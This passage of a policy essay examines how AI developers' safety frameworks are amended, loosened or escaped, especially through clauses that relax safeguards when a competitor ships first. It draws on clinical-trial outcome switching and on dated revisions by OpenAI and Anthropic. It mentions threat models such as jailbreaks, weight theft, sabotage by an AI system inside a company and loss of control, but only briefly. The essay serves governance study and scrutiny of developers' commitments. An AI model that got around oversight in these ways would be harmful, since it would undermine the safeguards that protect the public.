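The ISCHEMIA trial, a seven-year study of heart disease, is more contested. In January 2018, 11 months before its estimated completion, the trial changed its primary outcome from a composite of two kinds of event to a composite of five. According to *Downstream Change of the Primary Endpoint in the ISCHEMIA Trial*, the 2012 protocol let an independent panel make such a change if events were rarer than expected. But the full protocol appeared on the public registry only in February 2018, a month after the change, so even if the panel acted properly, outsiders could not have read the provision beforehand. An unpublished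 escape clause in a safety framework would have the same defect.

Clinical trial investigators often change the outcomes they planned to measure without saying so. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. They treated a switched outcome as correctly reported if the investigators had openly declared the switch. Even so, 58 trials (87%) had discrepancies that called for a correction. The trials correctly reported 76% of their planned primary outcomes and added 365 new outcomes of all kinds without declaring them. The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

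*Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials* (Holst, Haslberger and colleagues, 2023) examined every registered version of the plans for 292 trials at German university hospitals. The primary outcome changed at some point in 161 of them, though many of the changes were minor. Only 2 of those 161 trials reported the change in their publications. In 41 trials, a reader who compared the publication with only the latest registry entry would have seen no discrepancy. So requiring investigators to disclose changes achieves little unless somebody keeps the old versions and checks publications against them.

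The medical answer does not carry over directly to AI safety frameworks. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023), a review of 89 articles, takes the view that disclosed discrepancies give little cause for concern. That is reasonable for trials, because a reader who knows about a discrepancy can discount the result. But people who learn that Larkfield has raised T are still exposed to the model.

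The other difference is that Evans wants decisions to be independent of the trial's own results, whereas Larkfield's tests of its own model may be the best evidence anyone has about whether T makes sense. But for very large trials, Evans suggests that investigators use the first stage to choose an outcome and then test it only on data they collect afterwards. Larkfield could similarly use what it learns from one model to change the rule for the next.

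### Tests for a safety framework

The timing of a change is the easiest thing to check. If Larkfield already knew that a model needed S when it changed the rule, it knew what it stood to gain. But developers often discover that a rule is bad only when they first have to apply it, so late changes will include many honest corrections. It can also be unclear when a developer "knows" that a model has reached a threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, but had not classified it as Critical (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI paused Astra work that didn't meet its stricter controls. A less careful developer could delay the classification and amend the rule in the meantime, so the test should apply from the moment a developer can't rule out that its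 model has reached the threshold.

Direction matters because a stricter rule can't permit what the old one forbade. The same month, Free Press Journal reported in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds. OpenAI presented the rewrite as part of a tightening of standards, and if the new text is stricter throughout, it can't be a disguised violation, even though the timing looks suspicious. Loosening a rule isn't enough to show that a revision is a disguised violation. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced the commitments in seven developers' frameworks through twelve revisions and found 306 material changes to existing commitments, meaning changes to things like a commitment's scope, threshold or strength. Of these, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it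 to another document. Calling all of them disguised violations would be strange, since rules that cautious people wrote early may well need loosening.

The most important test is the developer's reason for the change. As with Schaab's waivers, that reason has to come from the rule's own purpose, which in Larkfield's case is to limit risk. One weakness of this test is that Larkfield produces most of the evidence and will probably look harder for flaws in the rules that cost it money. Cost is also sometimes relevant. If S were a hundred times more expensive than expected and prevented very little harm, insisting on it would be foolish. But then Larkfield should say openly that it has decided to accept more risk to save money, instead of calling the change a refinement.

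A fair procedure, with notice before the release, gives other people a chance to object. Following Evans, it should also give the decision to someone who gains nothing from the release. But a board can follow every step and still approve a self-serving change. Notice can also be incomplete. For eight of the revisions that Zhu traced, developers gave some account of what had changed, but they did not identify 64% of the material changes, or 30% if mentioning the general class of commitment counts as identifying a change. On the stricter count, they did not identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

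This doesn't show that developers hide weakenings. The gap almost disappears on the lenient count (33% against 30%), Zhu draws no conclusion about intent, and language models did much of the coding, with no human coder independent of Zhu. But the missing information makes the other tests harder to apply. Stelling, Murray and colleagues noted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) that some changes may show that developers have learned their original commitments were poorly calibrated, but outsiders can hardly tell this from weakening without a change log or rationale.

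It also matters whether other people have relied on the rule. An employee may have turned down another job because of it, or a government may have postponed a law. If Larkfield benefited from their reliance and then dropped the rule, it has treated them worse than if nobody had noticed the rule. However, reliance doesn't make a mistaken rule correct, and it is hard to measure when the general public relies on the rule. This test is probably a better guide to how much warning Larkfield owes than to whether it may make the change.

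A final test is whether Larkfield would accept the same change from a rival. If it would call a rival's amendment reckless, it shouldn't describe its own as a technical correction. However, developers may be too willing to say yes. Two companies that both want to release sooner could each approve of the other's looser threshold, while the public bears both risks. Larkfield might also have a fair reason to say no, such as a rival's poor security. The test works best when Larkfield has already commented on a real change by a competitor, because then it can't adjust its answer.

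### Four hard cases

Suppose a university publishes a laboratory study the day before Larkfield is due to release a model. The study finds that novices using models with higher test scores than Larkfield's did no better at lab work than novices using a search engine. Larkfield's board raises T that evening and ships the model the next morning. The timing and direction of the change count against the board, but the evidence is new, concerns risk and comes from outside Larkfield, so the change is a correction if the study is sound.

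Still, the board read one study in one evening while a release was waiting, and it might have been much slower to accept a study with the opposite result. A week's review by scientists with no stake in Larkfield would address most of that worry. If the evidence came from Larkfield's own tests of the waiting model, the case for keeping that model under the old rule and applying the new one to its successor would be stronger, even though this might delay a harmless model by eight months.

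Now suppose Larkfield acts a year ahead. It forecasts that next autumn's model will be above T, and its engineers expect S to take two years. The board raises T in a routine update and cites no new evidence about risk. No model above T exists yet, so the change passes a simple timing test. It is still a disguised violation, because the board changed the rule to permit a release that it expected the rule to forbid. Evans gives a similar warning about trials: investigators may sense how the results are going even if nobody has formally analysed them. The timing test should therefore cover what a developer expected as well as what it had built. One merit of acting early is that other people get a year to object.

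In the third case, Larkfield tightens its cybersecurity clause and drops S from its biology clause, then announces that it has strengthened its framework overall. The biology change is the one to test, regardless of the cybersecurity change, because it allows the waiting model to be released. Zhu used a similar rule for single commitments, counting one as weakened if it became stricter in one respect and looser in another.

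Telling a revision from a disguised violation is harder when both changes concern the same danger. Suppose Larkfield replaces S with identity checks that stop 80% of misuse attempts and monitoring that stops half of the rest. Then 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 of attempts succeed, the same as with S. But this assumes that people who get past the checks are no better than anyone else at evading the monitoring. If they are more skilled, and the monitoring stops only a quarter of their attempts, 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 succeed, 50% more than with S. Larkfield can fairly call the package an equal replacement only if it has tested the two measures together.

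In the last case, nobody changes the framework's text. Larkfield's testers begin by treating success on 20% of their test tasks as "serious help". A model scores 24%, and they raise the cut-off to 30% because some tasks turned out to be too easy. The next model scores 37%, and they raise it to 45% because other tasks resemble textbook exercises. Each reason may be true. But there has been no vote, notice or log entry, and someone comparing every published version of the framework would find no change.

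The same thing can happen in trials when investigators define an outcome vaguely. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a reanalysis of one trial under eight definitions of bleeding. The odds ratio ranged from 0.23, a large difference between the groups, to 0.94, almost none.

If the testers moved the cut-off so that the models would pass, they committed a disguised violation by reinterpretation. If nobody intended this, and each small change seemed reasonable to people who hoped to finish, the definition doesn't apply, although the public faces the same risk. This is a limitation of a definition that depends on purpose. Larkfield could avoid most of the problem by publishing a dated cut-off before it tests a model and treating any later change as an amendment.

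### Rules that need correcting

One might object that this is too suspicious. Developers wrote their first frameworks before they had seen the models those frameworks were for, so some of the rules were bound to be wrong. A bad rule can keep engineers busy on a safeguard that doesn't work and delay a useful model for no reason. Anthropic has also argued that rigid triggers can distort how a company assesses risk.

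Examples from medicine support this objection. *Group‐Sequential Designs With an Externally‐Driven Change of Primary Endpoint* notes that scientific consensus on suitable outcomes has shifted for several diseases, including dengue and pulmonary arterial hypertension. Evans thinks a change may even be ethically necessary if a trial would otherwise give doctors no useful information. He also describes a large aspirin trial that showed no likely benefit for its primary outcome, total deaths, but showed evidence of fewer heart attacks. The US Food and Drug Administration did not approve aspirin for preventing heart attacks, because that was not the outcome the investigators had named in advance.

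When COMPare criticised the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the journal's editors replied that specifying outcomes in advance is "not an altar at which to worship". Goldacre and colleagues answered that the reporting guidelines allow investigators to change outcomes after a trial has started, but require them to declare the changes and give reasons. The COMPare team also added two outcomes to its own study at the end and declared them.

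The same reply works for safety frameworks. The tests are about how a developer corrects a rule, so Larkfield can pass them even if it loosens a rule considerably. They also let it tighten a rule overnight, which matters because an early threshold can just as easily be too high as too low.

Still, a developer that waits for an outside review will sometimes hold back a safe model. Usually it loses a few weeks of sales, but in an emergency the delay could do much more harm. Suppose criminals are exploiting a flaw in hospital software, and Larkfield's unreleased model could help engineers fix it. Waiting for S would then be a mistake, but Larkfield could help the hospitals without raising T. Someone outside the company could approve temporary access for those engineers, and the rule would still apply to everyone else.

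## Clauses that loosen requirements when a competitor releases first

Of Larkfield's options, only an escape clause would let it ship the model without S and without breaking, rewriting or reinterpreting its rule. Escape clauses in real frameworks are mostly about competitors. A developer promises certain safeguards but reserves the right to relax them if a competitor goes ahead without them.

The idea goes back to METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, the September 2023 proposal for these frameworks. METR worried that cautious developers would slow down while incautious ones moved ahead as fast as they could, which might leave the world worse off, so it suggested that developers write some flexibility into their policies.

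### What the clauses permit

Under METR's sample language, a developer may in some scenarios keep making its models more capable even though its policy would require a pause. The developer must believe that other developers' progress creates unacceptably high risks, and it must have exhausted other ways of preventing them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It must also keep working with governments on immediate limits that would bind it and every other developer.

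METR attached an unusual disclosure requirement. A developer that invokes the clause must tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it is doing so and that its own scaling is no longer safe. It must also make clear that the catastrophic risks are immediate and come partly from its own systems. A chief executive who signs such a statement gives regulators a strong reason to intervene, so no company would use the clause lightly. METR did not require the developer to tell the public, though a company that told its whole staff could hardly keep the matter secret. It also set no minimum level of safeguards, beyond expecting the developer to keep testing rigorously.

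Anthropic's first policy, from the same month, had a narrower exception. Anthropic could imagine substantially loosening its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was scaling AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help prevent it. Ordinary commercial competition would not have qualified. Anthropic would loosen the restrictions only in consultation with governments, and would present its case publicly as far as possible.

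Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (October 2024) had a much broader exception in a footnote. If another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own required safeguards, because it would add only a little to the danger. It would then acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to regulate. The introduction to version 3.4 (2026) describes the previous policy as a commitment to acceptable risk regardless of what other developers did, which is a fair description of the main text but not of the footnote.

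OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most detailed clause, under the heading "Marginal risk". It applies if another frontier developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires in that capability area, on four conditions:

1. It has rigorously confirmed that this has happened.
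2. It publicly acknowledges that it is making the adjustment.
3. It assesses that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to validate this claim.

OpenAI's accompanying announcement gives a shorter version of the clause. It omits the duty to share information and mentions only a rival's release of such a system, whereas the framework also covers a rival that has developed one but not released it. Neither text specifies who does the confirming. Presumably it would be the Safety Advisory Group and the company's leadership. A board committee oversees their decisions on safeguards.

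Under METR's clause, a developer has to declare that what it is doing is dangerous, whereas under OpenAI's, OpenAI has to conclude that what it is doing makes no meaningful difference.

Google DeepMind's framework, as of February 2025, contains a vaguer reservation. The company presents some of its measures as recommendations for the whole industry and warns that its own adoption of them may depend on whether other developers do something similar. Meta's framework from the same month has no escape clause, but it could have a similar effect because its thresholds depend on whether a model would *uniquely* enable a catastrophic outcome. If a rival's model already enables that outcome, Meta's model arguably doesn't do so uniquely and therefore doesn't meet the threshold.

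OpenAI drew on Meta's criteria but avoided this problem, at least for biological and chemical threats, by comparing its models with the tools people had in 2021. A rival's release can therefore affect the safeguards OpenAI requires, but not whether OpenAI's own model counts as High.

| Text | Trigger | Who judges | What the developer must disclose | What floor remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's sample language (2023) | Others' scaling is unacceptably risky and other remedies have failed | The developer | To staff, board and authorities: its own scaling is no longer safe | Rigorous testing, but no minimum safeguards |
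| Anthropic, version 1.0 (2023) | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless rogue state | Anthropic, in consultation with governments | Its case for acting, as far as possible | None specified |
| Anthropic, version 2.0 (2024) | Another developer passes a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic | The overall risk from AI, including its own | None specified |
| OpenAI (2025) | Another developer has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI | The adjustment, and information showing that it is still more protective | Above the other developer's level |
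| Google DeepMind (2025) | Others do not adopt similar measures | Google DeepMind | Nothing specified | None specified |

### Use of the clauses so far

No developer appears to have publicly invoked one of these clauses by December 2026. OpenAI, which would have had the most obvious occasions to do so, publicly slowed development and tightened safeguards instead. In August, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It said its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI classified Astra as its first model with Critical cybersecurity capability and required stronger safeguards for it.

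In ordinary reviews of whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, OpenAI has its Safety Advisory Group consider the baseline risk from other developers' models and any public evidence of their safeguards. A competitor's careless release could therefore change what counts as sufficient without OpenAI invoking the marginal-risk clause. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, though perhaps only in summary. But in these reviews it doesn't have to announce an adjustment or keep its safeguards above the other developer's level, so the absence of an announcement doesn't prove that competitors had no influence.

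OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from May 2026 on how the company meets Californian and European requirements, has no competitor clause. OpenAI states there that it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds measures that sufficiently reduce the risk. So if OpenAI relaxed a safeguard under the Preparedness Framework, the release would still have to comply with the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

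### Keeping a rule by using its exception

Suppose Larkfield's rule had read: "We will not release a model above T without S, unless another developer has released such a model without comparable safeguards." A second fictional company, Brackwater, then releases a model above T with a poor filter. If Larkfield now ships its own model without S, it complies with its rule without amending it, because the rule never forbade a release in these circumstances.

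A rule can have an exception and still be binding. Ambulance drivers may go through red lights in an emergency, but they must still stop at them on the way home. In contract law, a promise with an exception isn't illusory if the person making it doesn't control whether the exception applies. "I will sell you my car unless my employer moves me abroad" is a real promise because the seller doesn't control what the employer does. Larkfield's rule is real by the same standard, because Larkfield doesn't control Brackwater.

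The condition is weaker than it looks. Larkfield doesn't control Brackwater's conduct, but it has a say in whether the condition is met, because it decides whether Brackwater's safeguards are "comparable" to S.

How much an exception weakens a rule also depends on how likely the exception is to apply. An exception for a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe leaves nearly all of the rule intact. But if Larkfield thinks, when it publishes its rule, that some competitor will almost certainly release a poorly protected model within two years, then it has promised S for two years and something slightly better than the worst competitor after that. People who remember only the first half of the rule will think it promised much more. Readers can't work out from the rule how well protected Larkfield's future models will be, only how they will compare with a competitor's.

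These clauses also don't specify when the original requirement applies again. If Brackwater fixes its filter in March, Larkfield ought to restore S, but OpenAI's four conditions wouldn't require it to. An exception that never ends has much the same effect as an amendment, but the board may not have had to vote on it.

### How small additions become a large total

Most of these clauses rest on an argument about marginal risk. If Brackwater's model already helps almost anyone who asks, Larkfield's filter protects very few people, because the users it blocks can go to Brackwater. Larkfield would give up a great deal of revenue for very little safety.

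The argument can be right for one developer but fail when several use it. In an example with invented numbers, Brackwater's filter stops 40% of misuse attempts. Larkfield and four other developers use S, which stops 90%, and all five have OpenAI's clause. After Brackwater's release, there are 100 successful misuse attempts a year worldwide. The five developers then replace S, one after another, with a cheaper filter that stops 41%. Most of the people who get past a cheaper filter could have used Brackwater's model anyway, so each replacement adds only 8 successful attempts a year, from people who couldn't get what they wanted elsewhere.

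| Developer | Attempts succeeding before it loosens | Added by loosening | Increase it can report | Attempts succeeding afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 8 | 8.0% | 108 |
| Second | 108 | 8 | 7.4% | 116 |
| Third | 116 | 8 | 6.9% | 124 |
| Fourth | 124 | 8 | 6.5% | 132 |
| Fifth | 132 | 8 | 6.1% | 140 |

Each developer can report that it increased the number of successful attempts by 8% or less, but together the five have increased it by 40%. The fifth developer does as much harm as the first but can report the smallest increase, because the other four have already raised the baseline.

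OpenAI's first condition, rigorous confirmation, wouldn't stop this, because Brackwater did release its model, but it might cause some delay. Outsiders often know little about a company's safeguards. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology complained that developers were launching models before or without the documentation they had promised. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) states that the company makes safety decisions without knowing its rivals' standards. If OpenAI took "rigorously" seriously, it might have trouble invoking its own clause.

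Public acknowledgement wouldn't stop five companies from lowering their safeguards in turn either, although five announcements would at least alert governments. OpenAI's clause doesn't require it to name the other developer, state how far it is lowering its safeguards or describe the total risk. METR's version would work better, since each company would have to tell the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

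The fourth condition limits how far each developer can loosen its safeguards, but the limit depends on the least protective developer in the industry. If that developer's safeguards stop 40%, every other developer may drop to 41%. If a newcomer releases a model that stops only 20%, the others may drop to just above 20%. The condition also works only if people can rank two sets of safeguards. One company may have the better filter and another the better protection against theft of its model, so each could claim to be more protective than the other.

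The third condition could still stop the process, depending on how a developer reads "meaningfully". If an increase has to reach 10% to be meaningful, all five developers pass. If 7% is enough, every developer fails while the total stays at 100. But a percentage test becomes easier to pass as the world becomes more dangerous. If another careless release raises the total to 120, eight more attempts are an increase of only 6.7%, so the first developer passes, and the others pass after it.

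A cumulative test would be better. If the five developers' adjustments together can add at most 10% to the original 100, the first developer can loosen, but the second has to keep S because loosening would bring the increase to 16%. However, whoever loosens first uses up most of the allowance, and someone has to keep count across companies that don't share their data. A simpler version would have each developer consider the total increase if everyone with the same clause used it. In the example, that increase is 40%, which no developer could call small.

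The example assumes a figure of 8. If Brackwater had let anyone download its model and remove the filter, each further model might add only half an attempt, and the five together would add 2.5%. The marginal-risk argument would then be sound.

But the argument applies only when would-be attackers have substitutes, which isn't true of every danger. Suppose a company runs a 2% risk each year of losing control of an AI system that does its research. A second company that takes the same risk adds to the total risk. If six companies do so and their risks are independent, the chance that at least one loses control in a given year is 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11%. OpenAI's clause covers AI self-improvement as well as weapons and hacking, and for self-improvement, the fact that a competitor is already taking the risk is a much weaker reason to take it too.

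### The reverse design in Anthropic's Appendix A

Appendix A of Anthropic's version 3.4 contains commitments about competitors that can add a requirement instead of loosening one. Anthropic starts with no duty to delay and acquires one in certain circumstances, whereas a developer with an escape clause starts with a strict requirement and may loosen it if others are careless. The appendix mainly concerns "highly capable" models, meaning those past the automated-R&D threshold. If Zinner's account of the amended stock-market filing is right, the appendix may already matter in practice.

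In the first scenario, Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. Anthropic must then delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second scenario, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make the same kind of strong argument. Anthropic must then match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, and delay until it can.

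| | Competitors' safety is strong | Competitors' safety is not strong |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic has a significant lead** | Delay until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead | The same |
| **Anthropic has no significant lead** | Delay until its protection matches or exceeds theirs | No duty to delay |

The bottom right cell describes several companies that are about equally advanced, at least one of which is careless. People worry most about an AI race in this situation, and it is the only one in which Anthropic has no duty to delay. Anthropic could still choose to delay, and it writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover.

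If Anthropic judged that AI systems like its own posed a high absolute risk across the industry, and relied partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, its Risk Report would also have to compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its decision. The report would have to discuss the benefits of continuing and describe what Anthropic had done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge significant absolute risks even when its own contribution is small. These duties preserve some of METR's duty of candour, but Anthropic only has to describe its efforts, whereas METR wanted a developer to have exhausted the alternatives.

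The two designs differ in what happens when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI has to confirm that a rival is careless before it may loosen its requirements, so they stay in place if it can't. Anthropic has a duty to delay only if it has clear evidence of its lead or strong evidence of its competitors' safety, so its clause, as worded, favours going ahead when in doubt. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies, and says it will then use its best judgment.

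Anthropic's duty in the second scenario is also easy to escape, because it applies only if all the relevant competitors can show that their safety is strong, and one careless company is enough to lift it. If there are five competitors, and each has an 80% chance of being able to show this, the chance that all five can is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, assuming that their chances are independent.

In the first scenario, the duty to pause can end before the risk is contained, because it can lapse once Anthropic loses its lead. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead and needs nine months to contain the risk. If it pauses, its competitors catch up within six months. If they are careless, Anthropic may then resume with the work unfinished.

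The design has the advantage of giving companies a reason to prove that they are safe. A competitor that publishes convincing evidence of its safety may help to create a duty for Anthropic. Under a third commitment, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match any markedly better safeguard that it could adopt at similar cost, though it doesn't promise to delay while it does so. If two evenly matched companies both adopted Appendix A and both had strong safeguards, neither could weaken them. But if both started with weak safeguards, neither would have a duty to delay, and each could cite the other's weak safeguards as the reason. Two companies with escape clauses would at least start from the strict requirement.

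### Whether developers should have these clauses

The best argument for competitor clauses is that a pause by a single developer may achieve nothing or do harm. Anthropic argues that if one developer stopped to put safety measures in place while others carried on without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It argues that the developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research and might lose its influence. It also said that this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

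A clause may also reduce the reward for carelessness. If Larkfield has to wait eight months for S whatever happens, Brackwater can sell its model for eight months without competition from Larkfield. If Larkfield can respond within weeks, Brackwater gains much less by being careless. And a developer that would abandon its rule under pressure is more honest if it says so beforehand and states the conditions.

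These arguments support a narrower clause than the ones developers have written. A developer that waits will lose its lead to a careless competitor only if that competitor is close behind and the wait is long. OpenAI's conditions don't require it to show either. A rival's system could have High capability and still be well behind OpenAI's best model, so OpenAI could relax its safeguards even when its lead was in no danger. OpenAI's own pauses in 2026 suggest that a leading company can stop for a few weeks without losing its lead, but they don't show that it could stop for a year.

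Critics objected to OpenAI's clause as soon as it appeared. Goldman and Kahn reported in *Fortune* that Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, responded that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". OpenAI could reply that it included the fourth condition to avoid such a race, since the condition forbids it from lowering its safeguards to the careless developer's level. The worked example suggests that this reply only partly works, because the condition still lets OpenAI and everyone else with the same clause lower their safeguards nearly to that level.

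Before loosening its safeguards in response to a rival, OpenAI would have to find that doing so didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. An honest assessment might rule out loosening them, especially for a model with Critical capability, so Tegmark's criticism is less convincing if it implies that OpenAI would follow a rival automatically. But OpenAI makes the assessment itself, and would do so while a competitor was taking its customers.

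The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus told *Fortune* that OpenAI was signalling that nothing it says about safety is "carved in stone". *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion about the framework as a whole. Both criticisms are fair, but deleting the clause wouldn't resolve them, because OpenAI could still amend its framework when a competitor released first. It would then have no obligation to confirm what the competitor had done or to stay more protective than the competitor. It would be better to improve the clause by adding a cumulative limit on risk, an end date and an outside judge. But even a good clause will restrain a developer only if amending the framework is harder than meeting the clause's conditions.

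## Revisions made as a requirement was about to apply

No developer appears to have invoked an escape clause, but developers have often amended their frameworks, sometimes days before they released a model that the old text would have covered. The table lists changes from 2025 and 2026 whose timing looks suspicious. The last column shows the number of days from each revision to the event beside it.

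| Revision | Old text | New text | Next event | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.1, 31 March 2025 | Define the next safety level's tests by the time a model needs the current level | Reconsider all thresholds at each upgrade of safeguards | Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | 52 |
| OpenAI version 2, 15 April 2025 | Persuasion is a tracked category; four risk levels | OpenAI handles persuasion elsewhere; two levels | o3 and o4-mini, 16 April 2025 | 1 |
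| Anthropic 2.2, 14 May 2025 | Security standard leaves out only highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders | Leaves out all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders | Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | 8 |
| Anthropic 3.1, 2 April 2026 | "Double" could mean pace or productivity | "Double" means pace | Models of 15 July 2026, which METR thought might be past the threshold | 104 |
| Anthropic 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Twice the pace expected without AI's help | Also twice the fastest earlier pace | The same models | 7 |
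| OpenAI, rewrite announced 18 August 2026 | Halt development at Critical until OpenAI has specified safeguards | None published | Astra, 3 September 2026 | 16 |

### Tests for the next safety level

In 2025 Anthropic still sorted its required safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter measures at each higher level. It had committed to define the evaluations for the next level by the time it developed models that needed the current one. For example, it would write the tests for whether a model needed ASL-4 before it had a model that needed ASL-3. Such a rule stops a company from setting the threshold for a danger when it already has a model that might cross it.

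Anthropic dropped this commitment in version 2.1, explaining in its change log that keeping it would add unnecessary complexity because capability thresholds don't naturally fall into discrete levels. It promised instead to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it moved to a new set of safeguards. Its next major model, Claude Opus 4, was the first it released under ASL-3 protections.

Anthropic's reason is a fair point about how to organise the policy, but it isn't evidence that the old rule misjudged a risk. Anthropic could have kept the substance of the rule by promising to write tests for each higher threshold separately. However, version 2.0 had already replaced fixed tests, which Anthropic thought might miss new risks or be too strict, with a duty to argue that a model was far enough from a threshold. After that change, a promise to define tests one level ahead made less sense.

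Version 2.1 also did part of what the old rule required. It added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also split the threshold for AI research in two and gave more detail on the safeguards for each part.

The public record doesn't show whether Anthropic could have finished the ASL-4 tests by May, so it is unclear whether this amendment was a disguised violation. If Anthropic could have finished them, the amendment permitted nothing new. Otherwise, the old text would have blocked the release of Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic removed it for a reason unrelated to risk.

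### Insiders and the ASL-3 security standard

ASL-3 security is meant to prevent the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A thief who has the weights can run the model without its filters. Until May 2025, the standard explicitly excluded only one group of employees from the threats it covered, "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and anyone inside the company whom a state had compromised.

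Anthropic gave a reason for each of the two dangers that called for ASL-3 security. For biological and chemical weapons, it argued that the danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that theft is less likely to cause this than a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards on almost any question. It added that relatively few employees could steal the model's weights. For automated AI research, it argued that the danger is sabotage by an AI system inside the company, which generally doesn't depend on theft.

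These reasons concern risk, so they are better than the one Anthropic gave for version 2.1. But a critic can reply that a single insider could post the weights online, giving anyone access to an unguarded model. Anthropic could not recall the weights, though a company can often patch a jailbreak. The small number of capable employees makes theft less likely but doesn't reduce the harm it would cause. How much less likely depends on how many employees have the necessary access, and Anthropic's change log doesn't include that number.

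Anthropic's timing is harder to defend. Its argument for the change rests on general facts about jailbreaks and theft, and the change log cites no new study or incident. Anthropic had already considered the question seven months earlier, when it clarified in version 2.0 which attackers the ASL-3 security standard covered. It reached a more lenient answer eight days before the standard first applied to one of its models.

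The amendment therefore loosened a rule without any new evidence that outsiders could examine. Nobody has proven that Anthropic adopted it to permit the release. If Anthropic's defences on 14 May already stopped sophisticated insiders, the old rule allowed the release and the amendment made no practical difference. If they didn't, the amendment let Anthropic release the model on time and describe its protections as ASL-3. The second possibility is somewhat more likely, because a company that already met the stricter standard would have had little reason to relax it that week.

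A security assessment from before 14 May could settle the question. The question would not arise if a savings clause had exempted models already in training from the revision, because Claude Opus 4 would then have had to meet the older standard.

### Persuasion and the lower risk levels

OpenAI published its first framework on 18 December 2023. According to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in an archive of AI governance documents, the framework limited a model's deployment or development based on its risk level. Persuasion was one of the categories OpenAI assessed. Version 2 removed that category, and OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini the next day.

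OpenAI explained the removal of persuasion by introducing five criteria for the capabilities it tracks. The risk must be plausible, measurable and severe. It must also be new, meaning that nobody could do the same harm with older tools, and its effects must be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It judged that persuasion didn't fit these criteria, and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions.

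OpenAI adopted the criteria in the same revision, so persuasion's failure to meet them shows how OpenAI reached its decision but isn't independent evidence that persuasion is less dangerous than OpenAI had thought. That failure also depends heavily on the definition of severe harm. Propaganda that swung a national election might do enormous damage without killing anyone or causing measurable economic loss.

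However, it is hard to show that the change allowed the release of a model that the old rule would have blocked. OpenAI had rated its earlier model o1 as Medium for persuasion, and the old framework allowed releases at that level. Unless o3 was much more persuasive, it would have passed as well. A company has little reason to evade a rule that isn't about to block a release, even if a gap of one day looks bad. The change matters more for later and more persuasive models, since the framework no longer requires OpenAI to withhold them because of their persuasiveness.

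OpenAI also dropped the Low and Medium levels, saying that they had played no operational part in its work. If so, dropping them did not allow OpenAI to do anything that the framework had previously prohibited. But outsiders lost an early warning, because they could no longer see from a Medium rating that a model was partway to High.

OpenAI listed both changes in its change log and gave reasons for them, which is more than most of the trial investigators in Goldacre's study did. However, thezvi called the log incomplete in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* and told readers not to depend on it.

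When OpenAI removed persuasion from its own framework, Fortune (2025) reported that some members of the European Parliament were worried about the draft code of practice for the EU AI Act, because it downgraded mandatory testing for disinformation risks to a voluntary consideration. About thirteen months later, in May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy outside rules. That document covers a closely related risk, "harmful manipulation".

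### Automated AI research

Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research twice in 2026. Version 3.1 specified that "double" referred to the rate of progress. Under that version, Anthropic's models could meet the threshold if progress was twice as fast as the company would have expected without significant help from AI, and AI was plausibly responsible for much of the difference.

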